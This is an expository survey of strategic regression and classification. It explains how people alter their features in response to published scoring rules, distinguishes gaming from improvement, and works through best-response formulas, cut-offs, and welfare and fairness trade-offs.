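# Strategic regression and the manipulation of published scoring rules

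## Scoring people who know how they are scored

Strategic regression is the study of prediction from data that people have had reason to change. A university, a lender or an insurer announces how it will turn a person's measured characteristics into a score. People who want a high score then alter those characteristics, and the organisation must predict from the altered values. In terms borrowed from economics, the party that announces the rule is the principal, and the person or firm it scores is an agent. The measured characteristics are called features, and the announced weights, written θ, make up the scoring rule.

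*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (Harris, Ngo and colleagues, 2022) explains its model using university admissions, a common example. Suppose a university announces that an applicant's score will be 0.6 times the coursework mark plus 0.4 times the test mark. An applicant with 70 for coursework and 60 for the test would score 66. A preparation course raises the test mark to 70, and so the score to 70. The applicant's file is now identical to that of someone who would have got 70 on both without the course. If the course taught mathematics, the applicant will probably do better at university too, but if it taught tricks for multiple-choice questions, it raised the score without making the applicant any better prepared for university.

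The university could try to keep its weights secret. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, doubt that this works for long, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions it produces. Regulation also sometimes requires disclosure. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Most researchers therefore assume the rule is public and study which rule to publish.

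### The order of play

The principal moves first by announcing θ. Each agent reads the rule and decides how much effort, a, to put into activities that might raise the score, such as studying or retaking the test. The effort moves the agent's features from their baseline values, b, which they would have had without effort aimed at the rule, to new values, x. The principal sees x but not b or a. It computes the score θᵀx, the sum of each feature times its weight, and admits, lends or sets a price accordingly. Later it learns the real outcome, y, which for a university might be the student's college grade average. It can then use x and y to revise the rule for the next group of agents, who will respond to the new rule.

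Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader commits to a move in public and a follower replies. Moving first helps the principal because it can choose θ with the agents' reply in mind. To predict that reply, it needs a model of how agents behave, usually that each agent picks the effort that maximises its score minus the cost of the effort. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) relaxes this slightly by letting only a fraction of agents respond while the rest stay at their baseline.

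An agent's type, which the agent knows but the principal does not, consists of its baseline features, its ability to change them, and whatever else affects its outcome. In admissions, family background is part of an applicant's type, since it can raise their test score and, separately, their later grades. Harris and colleagues assume that the university sees an outcome for every applicant it scores. This gives the university more information than it has in practice, where it learns the college grades only of students who enrol.

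### What a regression coefficient means

A principal usually gets its weights from past data by regression. The standard method, ordinary least squares (OLS), picks the weights, called coefficients, that minimise the squared prediction errors on that data. In *Strategic instrumental variable regression*, a plain-language account of the admissions work, Harris (2021) fitted such a model to records of 1,000 college students. The coefficients were 0.0015 for each point on the SAT, the American admissions test, and 0.5895 for each point of high-school grade average. So if two students have the same high-school grades but one scored 100 points higher on the SAT, the model predicts a college grade average 0.15 higher for that student.

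That is a comparison between two people. A published rule also raises the question of how one person's outcome changes when that person increases one score. Harris illustrates the difference with ice cream. People who eat more of it get more sunburn because sunny weather leads to both, but giving up ice cream doesn't prevent sunburn. The true coefficients, θ*, measure how much a person's real outcome changes when a feature changes.

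Harris also built a partly simulated version of the student data, with applicants from advantaged and disadvantaged backgrounds, and set the SAT's effect on college grades to zero. The OLS estimate still gave the SAT a weight of about 0.05 grade points per 100 SAT points. This isn't evidence about the real SAT, but it shows that OLS can put weight on a feature even when raising it doesn't improve the outcome. Applicants who read the weights will raise that feature anyway.

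### Gaming and improvement

An agent games a rule by changing a feature in a way that raises the score but not the real outcome. If the change raises the real outcome, it is improvement. The standard example of gaming comes from Hardt and colleagues. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might count books, and parents who hear of this can buy books that no one reads. If the child instead studies harder to get the same place, that is improvement.

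Much of what people do to raise their scores falls somewhere between real improvement and cheating. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, including working more effectively, coaching and cheating. Koretz thinks advocates of high-stakes testing want only three of them: more effective work, more teaching and harder work.

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the distinction into a causal question: what outcome would a person with given starting features have had if those features were changed? Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may build skill, or being skilled may lead people to contribute, and past data can show the same correlation in either case. The company's rule produces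 better engineers only if contributing builds skill.

An individual's features alone are also not enough to tell whether they came from real effort or gaming, as a classroom example from Kleinberg and Raghavan shows. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework only. A student who studies for six hours gains 12 points on each, and so does a student who cheats for four hours and copies for four. The teacher sees the same two numbers in both cases, so no formula applied to those numbers can distinguish the students.

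The teacher can still influence whether a student studies by changing how much each piece of work counts. With all the weight on the test, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the grade and an hour of studying adds 2, so a student who cares only about the grade cheats. With half the weight on each piece of work, studying still adds 2 points an hour, while cheating and copying add only 1.5. Studying raises the grade fastest whenever the test's share is between one third and two thirds, even though it is never the fastest way to raise either mark by itself. If an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points to a mark, however, one of them would beat studying under any split. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more elaborate grading formula would not make studying the better choice in that case, as long as higher marks never lower the grade.

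Miller and colleagues show that a rule that uses only non-causal features can still induce improvement, provided that the easiest way to raise those features is to improve something that does cause the outcome. Kleinberg and Raghavan's restaurant is an example. Good reviews and customer visits are signs of a good restaurant, and an owner can buy fake versions of either, but better cooking raises both at once.

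Harris and colleagues write the outcome as y = θ*ᵀx + o, where o stands for everything about the agent that affects the outcome apart from the features. In this model, a test point has the same effect on college grades whether the applicant gained it by studying or by cheating, so gaming can only mean raising a feature whose true coefficient is zero. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the two applicants by adding hidden features, such as how carefully a motorist drives, which an agent's effort can change along with the visible ones. Anyone who applies these models has to decide which description fits the case.

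The two words also carry a moral tone that the definitions do not support. Miller and colleagues point out that "good" and "bad" here usually mean good and bad for whoever runs the system. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the writer Virginia Eubanks's worry that if a child welfare risk score counts a family's use of food stamps or public housing, parents may give up help they need to look safe.

### Three goals for the principal

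An agent wants a high score, but the right goal for the principal is less obvious, as Harris remarks, and it depends on the setting. Shavit and colleagues distinguish three goals.

A scoring rule predicts accurately if the average squared gap between the score and the real outcome is small after agents have responded to the rule. An insurer cares about accuracy because it loses money if it prices a policy too low and loses the customer to a competitor if it prices too high. A rule can be accurate even if agents change their features in response to it. For example, insurers often give a discount to people who have taken a driving course, and new drivers take the course to get the discount. If the course makes them safer, the discounted price still matches their risk.

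A principal may instead want to estimate the true coefficients, bringing θ as close as possible to θ*. This matters to a university deciding whether to pay for tutoring, or one that expects its applicants to change in ways it cannot foresee. The remaining goal is to induce the highest average outcome y. A teacher who sets an exam may care more about the class learning the material than about ranking the students correctly.

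These goals can require different rules, and Shavit and colleagues construct a car-insurance case in which each goal favours a different feature. Complaining that a published rule "does not work" is therefore incomplete without naming the goal it missed. The unread books, for example, would ruin a university's predictions without lowering average college grades, though parents would have wasted money on them.

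### Where the setting comes from

Economists studied hidden effort long before computer scientists did. In the principal-agent models of Holmström (1979), Grossman and Hart (1983), and Holmström and Milgrom (1991), an employer cannot see how hard an employee works and has to reward results instead. Shavit and colleagues note that the principal in the economists' problem sees only the outcome and has to pay the agent. In their own problem, a university sees a list of features before any outcome exists, and the score itself is the reward. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the classic models typically deal with a single action and a single observed result, while a student divides effort among many activities that affect several marks.

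In computer science the subject grew out of spam filtering, where early work assumed that the sender and the filter had entirely opposed interests. Hardt and colleagues objected that this fits admissions badly, since a good student and a good college both gain from a match. Their 2016 paper gave the field the name strategic classification. It describes a game between a "Jury" that publishes an accept-or-reject rule and a "Contestant" who may accept a penalty to change its features. The Jury aims to classify each Contestant correctly by its original features, so every change counts as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan, and then Miller and colleagues in 2019, instead distinguished gaming from improvement. Miller and colleagues also proved that designing a rule that induces improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which.

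Papers from 2020 to 2022 responded to that result with linear regression models. Shavit and colleagues observed that a principal need not rely on old data, because each new rule it announces is an experiment on the agents. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), by Bechavod, Ligett, Wu and Ziani, reached a similar conclusion for a principal that refits its regression on each new batch of agents. Harris and colleagues extended the idea to agents whose hidden backgrounds affect both their features and their outcomes.

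The name "strategic regression" became established during the same years. In *Stateful Strategic Regression*, Harris, Heidari and Wu (2021) used it for a game in which a teacher grades the same student repeatedly. Because knowledge carries over from one test to the next but copied answers do not, a longer course lets the teacher induce studying that no single test could. In *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry*, Yu, Yang and Fan (2022) used the name for the one-round game, which they credited to Harris and co-authors. In that game, a school announces what its exam will stress, the student prepares accordingly, and the school sees only the manipulated result.

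Later work, beginning with *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023), has brought the causal version back to accept-or-reject decisions. Researchers are still studying the choice between gaming and improving. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models manipulation as taking little effort but possibly failing, and improvement as taking more effort but certain to work. In that model, the agents who gamble on manipulation are those already close to the pass mark. Podimata's survey of the whole area, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), uses the name in its title but acknowledges that "strategic" is the more common label. She also writes that the field has yet to find a concrete domain in which to apply its theory. Much of the work rests on proofs and simulations.

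### Strategyproof regression is a different problem

An older literature with a similar name deals with people who lie about outcomes. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) summarises a version in which the features x are public and fixed. Each agent supplies its own y for the data on which the principal fits the regression, and it may misreport y to pull the fitted line towards its true value. The paper's example is the clothing retailer Zara, which predicts demand at each shop partly from figures that the shops report. When popular items are scarce, managers have a reason to distort those figures.

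Suppose three shops have identical features, so the regression gives them all the same prediction, and their true demands are 2, 4 and 9. Least squares predicts the average, 5. The manager of the busiest shop wants a prediction of 9 and can get it by reporting 21 instead of 9. If the company had used the median, the prediction would be 4, and this manager could not raise it. Any report above 4 would leave it unchanged, and a report below 4 would lower it.

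A method is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Dekel and colleagues proved in 2010 that regression by least absolute deviations, which extends the median to data with features, is strategyproof. But Chen and colleagues showed that any strategyproof method has, in the worst case, at least twice the mean squared error of OLS.

In that literature a lie corrupts the data but doesn't change real demand, so the natural aim is to make honesty the best strategy for the agent. In strategic regression the agent changes x, and the outcome may change with it. A rule whose scores no agent could influence would end gaming, but as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, it would also give agents no reason to improve.

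## Modelling how an agent responds to the rule

Harris and colleagues assume, as most researchers do, that an agent maximises its score minus the disutility of its effort. A short formula then gives the agent's response to any rule.

### Deriving the best response

An agent divides its effort among several activities, and a lists the amount it puts into each. The effort conversion matrix E turns effort into features: the entry in row k and column j is the amount by which one unit of activity j raises feature k. The features become x = b + Ea and the score becomes θᵀ(b + Ea). Effort costs ½‖a‖², which is half the sum of the squared amounts, so the agent chooses a to maximise

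θᵀ(b + Ea) − ½‖a‖².

The agent can ignore θᵀb, since effort does not change it. One more unit of activity j raises the score by the jth entry of Eᵀθ, which adds up the activity's effect on each feature times that feature's weight. The extra unit costs a_j, because the derivative of ½a_j² is a_j. The agent adds effort for as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stops where the two are equal:

a = Eᵀθ.

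Substituting this into the features gives x = b + Gθ, where G = EEᵀ is the response matrix.

Suppose there are two features and two activities, with E = diag(1, 2). A unit of effort in the first activity raises the first feature by 1, and a unit in the second raises the second feature by 2. If the principal announces θ = (0.5, 0.5), a unit of effort adds 0.5 points to the score in the first activity and 1 point in the second. The agent's effort is therefore (0.5, 1), and its features move by (0.5, 2). The second feature moves four times as far as the first, although the weights are equal and the agent is only twice as good at changing it. This is because the agent puts twice as much effort into the second activity, where each unit adds twice as many points, and each unit also moves the feature twice as far.

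One activity can also raise several features. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, each unit of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, each unit of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and each unit of studying adds 2 to both. If each mark counts for half the grade and effort has the quadratic cost above, the student does 1.5 units of cheating, 1.5 of copying and 2 of studying, which raises each mark by 8.5. The response matrix has 13 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. The 4 means that adding 0.1 to the test's weight also raises the homework mark by 0.4, because the student studies more.

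The effort a = Eᵀθ does not depend on the baseline b, so a strong applicant and a weak one with the same E make the same effort. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a cost that applies directly to changes in the features. If that cost is ½dᵀHd for a change d, the agent changes its features by H⁻¹θ, whatever their initial values. The two models predict the same change when H⁻¹ = G. If all agents have the same G, every score rises by θᵀGθ and the ranking stays the same.

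### What the formula assumes

With a **linear score**, the rule adds up weighted features and the agent values each extra point equally. This suits an insurer that lowers its price steadily as the score rises, but is less suited to a university with a pass mark. One argument for linear rules is that Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom result holds generally: a linear rule can induce any pattern of effort that a more elaborate rule can, as long as raising a feature never lowers the score. Linear rules are also convenient because, as *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) points out, a formula gives the agent's response directly when the cost is based on ordinary distance. A non-linear rule generally requires a separate procedure to compute the response.

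A quadratic cost makes each extra unit of an activity cost more than the last, which keeps effort finite and spreads it across every activity that raises the score. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) instead assumes a constant cost per unit of each feature, so its agents change only the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. If a principal gives a small weight to a feature that is easy to game, the result is a little gaming under quadratic costs, whereas under constant costs there may be none, or all the effort may go into that feature if its cost is low enough. The quadratic formula also has no upper limit, so it can predict a mark of 104 out of 100.

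Under **full knowledge of the rule**, the agent knows θ and its own E. Podimata calls this assumption far from the truth and traces it to the convention in Stackelberg games that the leader announces its strategy. Researchers have proposed several models of partial knowledge, but none has become standard.

In a one-round model, the agent maximises its present score and ignores what its response might teach the principal. Yu and colleagues call such agents myopic, and keep this assumption even when they extend the game to a sequence of stages. A rule can still affect later rounds, however. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm whose first rule changes agents' cost of responding to its second, by an amount the firm cannot predict exactly. For instance, once tutors have set up courses for one entrance test, preparing for a similar test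 may be cheaper.

Suppose the principal never sees a, b or E. If there is one feature with a weight of 1, each agent's feature rises by its own w. An applicant with a baseline of 9 and w = 1 and an applicant with a baseline of 6 and w = 4 both end at 10, so the principal cannot tell them apart. If everyone had the same w and the principal knew it, it could subtract w from each applicant's feature to recover the baselines.

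### Agents who differ in ability, budget or willingness

Harris and colleagues let E vary from agent to agent, because a family that can pay for tutoring gets more from the same effort. Under the earlier rule θ = (0.5, 0.5), an applicant with E = diag(1, 2) gains 1.25 points, while one with E = diag(1, 1) gains 0.5. The better-resourced applicant could therefore start 0.7 points behind and finish ahead. The economists Frankel and Kartik showed in 2019 that information about individuals becomes "muddled" when some can game more easily than others. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) simulates such differences by drawing each agent's cost multiplier at random between 0.5 and 2.

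When agents differ, the average change in features is the average G times θ. A principal who calculates G for an agent of average ability will underestimate the average G. For example, with one feature, half the agents might gain 1 per unit of effort and the other half 3. Their values of w are 1 and 9, which average 5, but an agent who gains 2 per unit has a w of 4.

Kleinberg and Raghavan replace the quadratic cost with a fixed budget of effort, such as the hours left before an exam. Doubling every weight doubles effort in the quadratic model but has no effect in theirs, because the student has no more hours to give and the activities still rank in the same order. The models also differ in whether a principal can stop gaming altogether. When the two marks each count for half the grade, a student with a fixed budget spends all of it on studying, because studying raises the grade fastest.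 A student with quadratic costs also cheats and copies, and would do at least one of these however the marks were weighted.

The disagreement arises because the quadratic cost, questionably, treats each activity separately, so the first minute of cheating adds almost nothing to the total cost even for a student who has already studied for ten hours. Under a budget, every minute spent cheating is a minute not spent studying. A budget probably better describes one person with limited time, while separate costs may suit a firm that can hire different people for different tasks.

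A model can also let only a fraction p of agents respond, so that the average change in features is pGθ. This allows for people who haven't read the rule or don't care about the score, but p cannot be inferred from averages alone. With one feature and a weight of 1, the average rises by 1 if everyone responds with w = 1, but also if a quarter of agents respond with w = 4, each moving by 4, while the rest don't move. The agents who respond need not be a random sample. Podimata mentions work by Dong and colleagues (2018) in which agents with good outcomes never respond. That seems reasonable for spam, since few people reword an honest email to get past a filter.

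### Agents who learn the rule from their peers

Banks rarely publish their scoring rules in full, and people who want a loan may ask friends who have applied for one. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) models different groups learning about the same rule in this way. Some members of each group first receive scores for their unaltered features. The others fit a regression to those features and scores, and respond to the weights it gives.

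The peers' data may leave some weights undetermined. If none of an applicant's friends has ever had a mortgage, their scores contain no information about how the bank treats mortgages. Bechavod and colleagues assume that agents are risk-averse and do not spend effort on changes whose effect they cannot infer. The group's estimate is Πθ, where the matrix Π keeps the part of the rule that the peers' features reveal and removes the rest. The response becomes x = b + GΠθ.

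In one example, three features have true coefficients θ* = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and are equally hard to change. One group can learn only the weights on features 1 and 3, and the other only those on features 2 and 3. If the principal uses θ* as its rule, the first group changes its features by (2/3, 0, 1/3) and the second by (0, 2/3, 1/3). Their real outcomes improve by a combined 1.11. Giving each feature a weight of 0.58 raises the total to 1.15, because it puts more weight on feature 3, which has the smallest effect on the outcome but is the only feature both groups will change.

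The groups' costs can also differ, and the rule that maximises their total improvement may then leave one group worse off. Bechavod and colleagues give an example with two features, of which only the second affects the real outcome. The best rule has weights of about −0.64 and 0.77. The second group can learn only the first weight, which is negative, so the group lowers its first feature. Its lowest-cost way of doing this also lowers its second feature, and its real outcome falls by 0.16. The rule still maximises the total because the first group gains 2.11.

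The harm comes from the difference in costs. Even if both groups in the example had full information, the rule that maximizes total improvement would lower the second group's outcome by about 0.06. Bechavod and colleagues prove that this rule harms neither group if one group's costs are a multiple of the other's, whatever each group knows about the rule. They also prove that neither group is harmed if both know the whole rule and the principal uses θ*, because each group's outcome then changes by θ*ᵀGθ*, which is never negative. They argue that this gives even a bank that mainly wants accuracy a reason to disclose more of its rule.

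To see how large the differences between groups might be, they used two public datasets, one of credit card customers in Taiwan and one of American adults. They split people by age, education, and either marital status or country, assumed that each group knew the rule only along the five main directions of variation in its own data, and gave everyone the same costs. Every group improved, but the size of the improvement differed. In the Taiwanese data, the difference was 0.34 between age groups and 0.05 between education groups. In the American data, it was 0.66 between people from Western countries and everyone else. They calculated people's responses from the formula and chose the groups based on what they call folklore about social circles, so these figures illustrate the model but do not measure anyone's behaviour.

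Podimata's survey describes other ways to model imperfect knowledge. Cohen and colleagues (2024) give all agents the same prior beliefs about the rule and let the principal release information gradually. Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) study agents who misjudge how much each feature counts. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error a principal incurs by hiding its rule. This price can be positive or negative, because hiding the rule also makes it harder for the principal to predict how people will respond.

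### Strategic classification

Many principals use features only to accept or reject people, which is the case that Hardt and colleagues' game between a Jury and a Contestant describes. Each member of a population has features x and a correct label h(x), which is 1 for those who should be accepted and −1 for the rest. The Jury publishes a classifier f that assigns 1 or −1 to every possible set of features. The Contestant then replaces x with Δ(x), at a cost c(x, Δ(x)). The two payoffs are:

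- for the Jury, the probability that h(x) = f(Δ(x)), so that the decision after the change matches the correct label for the original features
- for the Contestant, the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, a gain of 2 for the Contestant. A Contestant whom the classifier accepts changes nothing. A rejected Contestant makes the lowest-cost change that would lead to acceptance, provided it costs less than 2. In the simplest version the Jury knows every correct label, while in the more realistic version it knows the cost function but sees only a sample of people with their labels.

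The main result applies to separable costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function, which assigns a cost to each set of features, and the Contestant bears the difference. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. A linear cost is a special case in which raising each feature has a constant cost per unit and lowering it is free.

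Suppose each book costs 0.1, acceptance is worth 2, and the Jury wants to accept the children of households that originally had more than 50 books. A family will buy at most 19 books to get in, since 20 would use up the whole gain. The Jury can therefore set the cut-off at 70. A family with 51 books buys 19 more and gets in, while a family with 50 buys none. Every decision is correct, but families that started with 51 to 69 books had to buy books they didn't need.

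The same idea works when the correct labels follow a more complicated pattern. A family with 45 books can reach any file that a family with 40 can, and at lower cost. No classifier can therefore accept the family with 40 and reject the family with 45, so the Jury only has to decide how far down to accept. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm tries each possible starting point on the labelled sample, picks the one with the fewest errors, and sets the published cut-off 2 units of cost above it. They prove that, with enough examples, its accuracy comes as close as desired to the best any classifier could achieve. It runs quickly even when the correct labels follow a pattern that would be very hard to learn, because the Contestant's ability to move makes the pattern's fine detail irrelevant.

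For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to get very close to the best accuracy, so a fast algorithm is unlikely to exist. This holds even if the cost behaves like a distance and the Jury knows every label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, it is also intractable to find a classifier that the Jury cannot improve by changing its decision on any single set of features. The quadratic cost of the regression model is not separable, so Hardt and colleagues' algorithm does not cover it.

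Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assigned a rough cost to changing each of 15 features. The cost was low for adding words, for example, and high for removing a link, because the link was often the point of the message. They then computed how spammers would respond, using a different cost function from the one they had given the algorithm. Even when the spammers changed their messages only a little, the algorithm still classified more tips correctly than a support vector machine, a standard classifier that does not account for gaming.

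### How a cut-off differs from a linear score

A linear score gives every agent the same reward for an extra point, whereas a cut-off rewards an extra point only if it takes the agent over the line. Suppose x = b + a, where b is the agent's starting value and a is its effort, which reduces its payoff by ½a². The principal offers a prize worth 1 to everyone who reaches 10. An agent that starts a distance d below the cut-off gives up ½d² to reach it, so the effort is worthwhile if d is less than √2, or about 1.41. Agents within that distance move exactly to 10, and all the others stay where they are. Under a linear rule with a weight of 1, everyone moves by 1.

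| Baseline | Feature under the cut-off | Feature under the linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 8.7 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |

The linear rule preserves the differences between these agents. The cut-off makes the second and third identical, so the principal could not recover their baselines even if it knew the cost of effort exactly. The cut-off also leaves no one between 8.59 and 10. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove that any accept-or-reject rule must produce a jump of this kind in the data when perfectly informed, rational agents respond to it. They say real credit scores show no such jump.

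They also found that conclusions about cut-offs can depend heavily on the assumption that every agent responds. A principal that keeps refitting its classifier hopes to reach a fixed point, a rule that stays the same when refitted on the data it produced. If a randomly chosen fraction of agents ignore the rule, however small the fraction, no such classifier exists any longer. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, presents this as an example of the tension between modelling individuals precisely and describing the population believably.

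Jagadeesan and colleagues propose that each agent instead responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, θ + ξ, where ξ is a random error that averages zero. Some agents then aim too high and others fall short, so the jump disappears and fixed-point rules exist again. The errors matter less in the linear model. Effort becomes Eᵀ(θ + ξ), but if the errors are unrelated to ability, the average change in features is still the average G times θ.

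An applicant who is unsure where the cut-off lies can respond to a pass-or-fail decision as if it were a linear score. Suppose the applicant thinks the pass mark is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 15. Each extra point then raises the chance of a prize worth 1 by a tenth. From any starting point well inside that range, the applicant's best effort is 0.1, the same as under a linear rule with a weight of 0.1. The linear model may suit a university whose pass mark depends on each year's applicants, but the cut-off model is necessary for a lender that advertises a minimum credit score.

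## Comparing the rise in score with the real outcome and the effort spent

When agents respond to a rule, they spend effort and their scores rise, but their real outcomes may not improve. The response x = b + Gθ, derived in the previous section, gives the size of each change.

### Score, outcome and effort

The rule θ moves an agent's features by Gθ. As a result:

- the score rises by θᵀGθ, because each feature counts with its announced weight
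- the real outcome rises by θ*ᵀGθ, because each feature counts with its true coefficient
- the agent's effort, a = Eᵀθ, costs ½‖Eᵀθ‖², which equals ½θᵀGθ.

Because the cost of effort is quadratic, the rise in score is twice that cost, whatever the scoring rule. The cost of each additional unit of effort rises steadily from almost zero to the amount the unit adds to the score, so on average a unit costs half of what it adds. Other cost functions give other ratios: if effort a in a single activity cost ¼a⁴, the score would rise by four times the cost.

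The rise in outcome has no fixed relation to the rise in score or the cost of effort. In the earlier example E = diag(1, 2), so G = diag(1, 4). Suppose θ* = (1, 0), so only the first feature affects the outcome. Under the rule θ = (0.5, 0.5), the features rise by 0.5 and 2. The score rises by 1.25, but the outcome rises by only 0.5. The effort costs 0.625, which is 0.125 more than the improvement is worth. The table compares this rule with others.

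| Announced weights | Rise in score | Rise in outcome | Effort cost | Outcome minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The outcome can also fall, even if every weight is positive. Suppose the features are a coursework mark and a test mark, and preparing for the test takes time from coursework. Each unit of test preparation raises the test mark by 2 but lowers the coursework mark by 1, while each unit of study raises the coursework mark by 1. With equal weights of 0.5, the two effects on coursework cancel, so the outcome does not change. With weights of 0.4 on coursework and 0.6 on the test, the score rises by 0.8 and the outcome falls by 0.4.

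### The rule with the greatest net gain

The last column of the table leaves out the score itself, because one party's gain from a higher score is often another's loss. An insurer pays for the discounts it gives, and a university with a fixed number of places admits one applicant instead of another. What remains is the real improvement minus the effort that produced it:

θ*ᵀGθ − ½θᵀGθ = ½θ*ᵀGθ* − ½(θ − θ*)ᵀG(θ − θ*).

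Completing the square gives the right-hand side. Its first term does not depend on the rule, and the second is never positive, so the net gain is greatest at θ = θ*. Any other rule reduces the net gain by ½(θ − θ*)ᵀG(θ − θ*). Under θ*, each unit of effort raises the agent's score and real outcome by the same amount, so the agent stops when further improvement is no longer worth the effort.

In the example, the greatest possible net gain is 0.5, and the rule (0.5, 0.5) falls short of it by 0.625. Of this shortfall, 0.5 is the cost of the agent's effort on the second feature, which does not improve the real outcome. The other 0.125 arises because the rule gives the first feature only half its true weight, so the agent puts too little effort into it.

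The loss depends on the size of the weights as well as their proportions. The rule (2, 0) rewards the right feature but induces so much effort that there is no net gain. A principal that must weight the two features equally would do best to announce (0.2, 0.2), which gives a net gain of 0.1. Weights on features that no one can change have no effect on the loss, because they induce no effort.

The formula assumes that a point of outcome is worth as much as a point of score is to the agent. If a point of outcome is worth v times as much, the best rule is vθ*. The formula also assumes that effort affects the outcome only through the observed features. In the model of Shavit and colleagues, effort can also change hidden features, so θ* may not be the best rule.

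The rule that raises the outcome most may not give the largest net gain. Bechavod and colleagues call the total improvement across groups "social welfare", but they do not subtract effort from it. Suppose the second feature also has some effect, with θ* = (1, 0.5). Among rules whose weights have the same sum of squares as θ*, (0.5, 1) raises the outcome most, because the second feature is easier to move. It raises the outcome by 2.5, compared with 2 for θ*, but requires 2.125 units of effort, compared with 1. A later section covers how to find such a rule when the principal does not know G or θ*.

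### Why the principal does not see the waste

Suppose a university cares about the average college outcome and announces the rule (0.5, 0.5). The outcome rises by 0.5. If the university then doubles both weights, the gain doubles to 1, but the applicants' effort cost rises from 0.625 to 2.5, and 80 per cent of it goes into the second feature, which doesn't affect the outcome. In general, multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the improvement by that number and the effort cost by its square.

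The university does not bear the burden of this effort, so its own reward does not reflect it. In the general model of Yu and colleagues, the principal also aims to maximise its own reward, without counting the agents' effort.

The university cannot see the waste in applicants' files either, because an applicant who has made an effort can look the same as one who started with those features. If it has records from before the rule, it could still compare average scores and, if they had risen by 1.25, halve that to estimate the effort cost. But this estimate assumes that the cost is quadratic, which the university does not observe, and that applicants' baselines have stayed the same.

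Competition can make the effort even less rewarding. *Strategic ranking* models admissions in which an applicant's reward depends on their rank after everyone has made an effort. When all applicants have the same G, the ranking doesn't change, so each applicant in the example would spend 0.625 in effort just to keep their rank. An applicant who alone made no effort would fall behind.

### Applicants who differ only in their ability to game

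The rule θ* gives each agent its greatest net gain, whatever the agent's G. The same rule is therefore best for all agents by this measure, but their gains or losses under a worse rule can differ greatly.

In the previous section, the rule (0.5, 0.5) raised a better-resourced applicant's score by 1.25 and another's by 0.5. If only the first feature affects the outcome, both applicants' real outcomes rise by the same 0.5, and the better-resourced applicant's 0.75-point advantage comes entirely from effort that doesn't improve the outcome.

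Harris and colleagues treat this as a question of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar predictions. Two agents count as alike if they have the same baselines for the features that affect the outcome and the same ability to change them. A rule is fair in their sense if the gap between any two agents' scores is no larger than the difference between the agents in these respects. They prove that θ*, scaled to length 1, always meets this condition.

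A scoring rule that uses non-causal features may give different scores to two agents who are alike in everything causally relevant. The gap comes partly from different starting values of the non-causal features and partly from different abilities to change them. Harris and colleagues give an example with n features, half of which affect the outcome. Two agents start with identical features and can change the causal ones equally well, but only one can change the non-causal features, raising each by √n per unit of effort.

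If a non-causal feature has weight θᵢ, the first agent raises it by nθᵢ, which adds nθᵢ² to the score. With a weight of 1/√n, each non-causal feature adds one point. The agents' scores therefore differ by n/2 points, or 5 with ten features and 50 with a hundred, although their real outcomes are equal.

The example is somewhat artificial, because the first agent's advantage grows with the number of features. If that agent could raise each non-causal feature by 2 per unit of effort regardless of how many there were, the gap would stay at 2 points. The result shows that the fairness condition does not limit the harm from a wrong rule, but in any real case the size of the gap depends on how unequal people's abilities are.

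The definition also permits inequalities that people may find unfair. If one family's tutoring raises a causal feature more than another's, θ* rewards the difference because the outcome also improves more. Harris and colleagues also acknowledge that their notion of similarity may be hard to estimate from observational data.

### The social cost of a stricter cut-off

A principal using an accept-or-reject rule can protect itself from gaming by raising the cut-off, as in the earlier example of families buying books. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) studies how this affects people who are truly qualified. Its measure, social burden, is the average cost they would have to bear to be accepted. The average includes those who would choose not to bear that cost, so it does not depend on whether people respond optimally.

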